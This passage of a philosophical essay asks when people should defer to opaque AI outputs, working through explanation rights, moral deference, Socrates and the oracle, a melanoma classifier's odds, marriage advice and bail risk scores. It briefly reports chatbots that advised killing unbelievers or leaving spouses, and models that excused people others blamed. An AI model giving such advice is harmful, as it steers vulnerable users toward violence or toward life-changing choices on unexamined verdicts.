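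This argument applies even to an accurate model. A model that rated 95 percent of teachers correctly would still leave the other 5 percent with no way to show that their ratings were wrong.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reply that in most cases people have no right to an explanation, because it would be superfluous, impossible to get, or a poor way to get what people want from it. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare to support a general right. They also ask why automated decisions should need more justification than other policies that rest on complicated science.

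Their point about better means is somewhat persuasive. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) separates explaining a decision from contesting it. An organisation chooses what goes into its explanation, but someone contesting a decision can choose what to ask. The paper proposes letting people run the system again with changed inputs and use the results in an appeal, without seeing inside it. A rejected borrower could find out whether she would have got the loan if her file hadn't included an unpaid bill that wasn't hers. But she would first have to know that the bill was in her file, so contesting a decision still depends on some disclosure.

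Another argument for giving reasons is practical. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) cites research showing that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when authorities explain them clearly. That matters to a government, but this argument differs from Vredenburgh's, since a soothing explanation could also make people accept a wrong decision.

The law partly supports the right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the rules in several jurisdictions. European data protection law entitles people to information about the logic of certain automated decisions, and in a 2025 case about the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's highest court ruled on what this requires. The United States has no general right, though lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit. A Colorado law that takes effect in January 2027 will require explanations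 of consequential decisions.

### Moral advice

Many philosophers who would readily defer to a doctor object to deferring on moral questions. Alison Hills, for example, argues that a person should aim to understand why an act is right or wrong, which includes being able to explain why and to judge a similar case. A man who tells his sick friend the truth only because that was an AI model's answer may do the right thing without understanding why it is right. If the friend then asks him not to tell her children, he can't tell whether the same answer applies.

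Defenders of moral deference reply that a person's own judgment may be a worse guide than someone else's. A manager who knows he dislikes an employee might treat her more fairly by accepting an impartial colleague's view on whether to dismiss her. She would rather keep her job than have him understand why he was wrong to fire her. This argument is convincing when there is good evidence that the colleague judges fairly. Such evidence is harder to get for a language model. When researchers compared models' verdicts on personal disputes with those of a Reddit community, the models excused about half the people the community had blamed.

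Lee, Robson and Sinclair, in *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, explore a position between these two. On this view, it is never reasonable to form a moral judgment because someone else holds it, but it can be reasonable to revise your own because someone disagrees. The disagreement is a sign that you may have reasoned badly, even though it is not a reason why the act is wrong. So if a model objects to the manager's plan, he should go back over his reasons.

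Giving people reasons may not make them think much harder. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) found that language models' advice on everyday moral dilemmas was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, though bad reasons could make it less persuasive. People seemed to judge each reply by whether it looked good enough, and did not rely on the model's past performance.

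In *Deus ex machina* (2023), the anthropologist Webb Keane and the philosopher Scott Shapiro think that people will treat AI as an oracle especially on moral questions. They describe traditionalists on the Indonesian island of Sumba, who read entrails and use procedures like casting lots. The Sumbanese do this for troubling questions, especially moral and political ones, rather than for ordinary technical or farming questions. They don't try to explain how the procedures work, and Keane and Shapiro think this opacity is part of the procedures' power. Chatbots also give answers that nobody can explain, appear to know everything, have no body and speak with certainty. Keane and Shapiro warn that people will therefore hand moral decisions to chatbots, and they mention apps that answer in the name of Jesus or Krishna, including some Krishna apps that had already advised killing unbelievers.

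Divination on Sumba is not representative of divination everywhere. Marcus says that Romans took moral questions to philosophers, and at Dodona most people asked about practical matters such as marriage, work and travel. Keane and Shapiro's description of chatbots is partly out of date, since many chatbots now link to sources and write out some reasoning. But the worry about what people ask them is well supported. In the conversations that Cheng and colleagues studied, people who wanted to understand someone or judge an action asked for a verdict more than nine times in ten. The evidence that opacity itself gives an answer power is weaker. Landes and colleagues' result suggests only that an answer loses little power when the reasons are left out.

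Keane and Shapiro want chatbots to show their evidence and state probabilities. This would help with factual questions. For a moral question, "70 percent likely to be wrong" would only make the verdict look like a measurement, unless somebody could say what the model had been right about 70 percent of the time.

### Socrates and the oracle

Plato's *Apology*, his version of Socrates' trial speech, describes another way to treat an answer given without reasons. The Pythia told Chaerephon that nobody was wiser than Socrates. This baffled Socrates, who did not think he was wise at all. He assumed that the god could not be lying, but he still went looking for somebody wiser, so that he could go back to the oracle with a counterexample.

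Socrates began with a politician who had a reputation for wisdom, and found that the man only thought he was wise. The poets had written fine things but could not explain them, so he concluded that they composed by a kind of inspiration, like prophets. The craftsmen knew their trades, but because of this they believed they also understood the most important matters, and this mistake outweighed their skill. In the end he decided the god had meant that human wisdom is worth little, and that the wisest person is one who, like Socrates, knows this about himself.

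Socrates assumed the oracle was true and tested only what it meant, so no result could have counted against the god. Nobody should trust a language model that much, but his method works just as well without the faith. He treated a flattering answer as a claim to investigate and looked first for the cases most likely to refute it. The craftsmen he questioned are also a warning about models, because their real skill in one field made them overconfident in another.

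### A medical prediction with known accuracy

A dermatologist photographs a woman's mole, and an AI system flags it as suspicious. In tests on similar patients, the system caught 90 percent of melanomas and cleared 90 percent of harmless moles. At this clinic, 20 moles in every 1,000 are melanomas. The system will therefore flag 18 melanomas and 98 harmless moles, so her mole has a 16 percent chance of being cancer.

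Quintus and Durán would let the doctor rely on that figure, even if nobody can say what the system detected. Schmidt and Blatt would agree, provided that she understands it. If she hears "90 percent accurate" and tells the patient that the chance of cancer is 90 percent, they will both believe something false, even though the system is good. Schmidt and Blatt would also ask what she plans to do, because a 16 percent chance is enough to justify removing the mole and examining it, but not starting treatment for cancer.

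The two views give different answers if the dermatologist thinks the mole is harmless. A strict preemptionist would have her ignore her own opinion and keep the chance of cancer at 16 percent. Lange would have her combine her opinion with the system's. If she classifies 70 percent of each kind of mole correctly, and her errors are independent of the system's, the chance falls to about 7 percent. Most patients would still want the mole removed, so the disagreement doesn't change the decision here, though it would matter if the operation were dangerous.

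The patient's claim to an explanation of the system is fairly weak, because she can refuse the operation or see another doctor. She does need an explanation of the recommendation, and the doctor can give one that would satisfy Buijsman by telling her that about one in six flagged moles turns out to be cancer and that removal leaves a small scar. The patient still decides whether removal is worth the scar.

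### Whether to leave a marriage

A woman tells a language model about her marriage and asks whether she should leave her husband. Reliabilism gives her no grounds for deferring to its answer because, as with the quarrel over the inherited house, there are no known right answers to test the model against. Under Lange's first condition, she should also hold back. If the model has a good record, she could reasonably rely on it for some facts, such as what a divorce costs where she lives, and check the important ones with a lawyer.

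Hills's objection applies even if the model's advice is right. If the advice is to leave and her husband starts treatment for his drinking a month later, she cannot tell whether it still holds, because she never knew what it depended on. Vredenburgh's right does not help her, since the model has no power over her. But she may owe her husband and children reasons of her own, and a chatbot's recommendation isn't one. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only where people accept responsibility for them, and nobody at the company that made the model will vouch for the claim that her marriage is over.

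Lee, Robson and Sinclair's middle position allows the model a larger role. If it points out that what she calls ordinary quarrels include threats and control of her money, she has good reason to reconsider her view of the marriage and to talk to someone who knows the couple. Keane and Shapiro, who mention a chatbot that told users to leave their spouses, should not object to this, because she still makes the judgment herself.

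It is reasonable to follow advice without reasons when delay could be dangerous. If a woman tells an AI that her husband has threatened to kill her, and it advises her to go somewhere safe that night, she should go before working out whether she agrees. Staying could get her killed, while an unnecessary night away would do her little harm, and she can still decide about the marriage later.

### A bail decision

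A judge must decide whether to release a man before his trial, and a program rates him as likely to miss his court date. SAPIENS compares a case like this with the Zande poison oracle and objects that such predictions rest on correlations, without a model of causes. By Quintus's standard, a properly measured correlation would be enough. Measuring it is difficult here because a court that jails a man never learns whether he would have appeared, just as a bank that refuses him a loan never learns whether he would have repaid it.

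Even an accurate risk figure does not settle whether to jail a defendant. If 30 percent of people with this rating miss their court date, a judge who jails all of them will lock up seven who would have returned for every three who would not. On Durán's view, the judge can rely on the 30 percent figure, provided that the record comes from similar defendants and the other indicators are sound. Schmidt and Blatt would demand stronger evidence because the defendant's liberty is at stake. But no test of the program can show whether a 30 percent risk justifies jailing someone who hasn't been convicted. That is a moral question, and the judge or the legislature should be able to defend the answer.

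Vredenburgh's argument is strongest here, because the man cannot take his case to a different state. MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy* summarises a similar argument by the philosopher Seth Lazar, who holds that people must be able to know how those in power govern them and to challenge it. If the man learns that the rating depends on a missed hearing in 2024, he may be able to show that the hearing was for somebody else with the same name. The court could then run the program again without that hearing. Karlan and Kugelberg might say that this takes only an accurate file and an appeal. He could manage without an account of the program's inner workings, but he would still need to know which information had counted against him.

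The hardest choice is between an opaque program and a less accurate method that everybody can read, such as a points scale. Suppose that, out of every 100 defendants who would have returned to court, courts using the opaque program jail 15 and courts using the scale jail 18. A reliabilist would choose the opaque program. But if defendants can spot false entries on the scale, and appeals quickly free four of the 18, only 14 remain in jail and the scale has better results too. Courts could settle the dispute over results by counting how many such defendants remain in jail under each method.

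If the opaque program still does better after the appeals, the two views differ in principle over whether reducing wrongful detentions matters more than giving each defendant a chance to answer the case against him. For a difference of one person in 100, the readable scale seems better because it gives all 100 a way to defend themselves. If the difference were ten in 100, the ten additional people wrongly jailed would also have a strong complaint.
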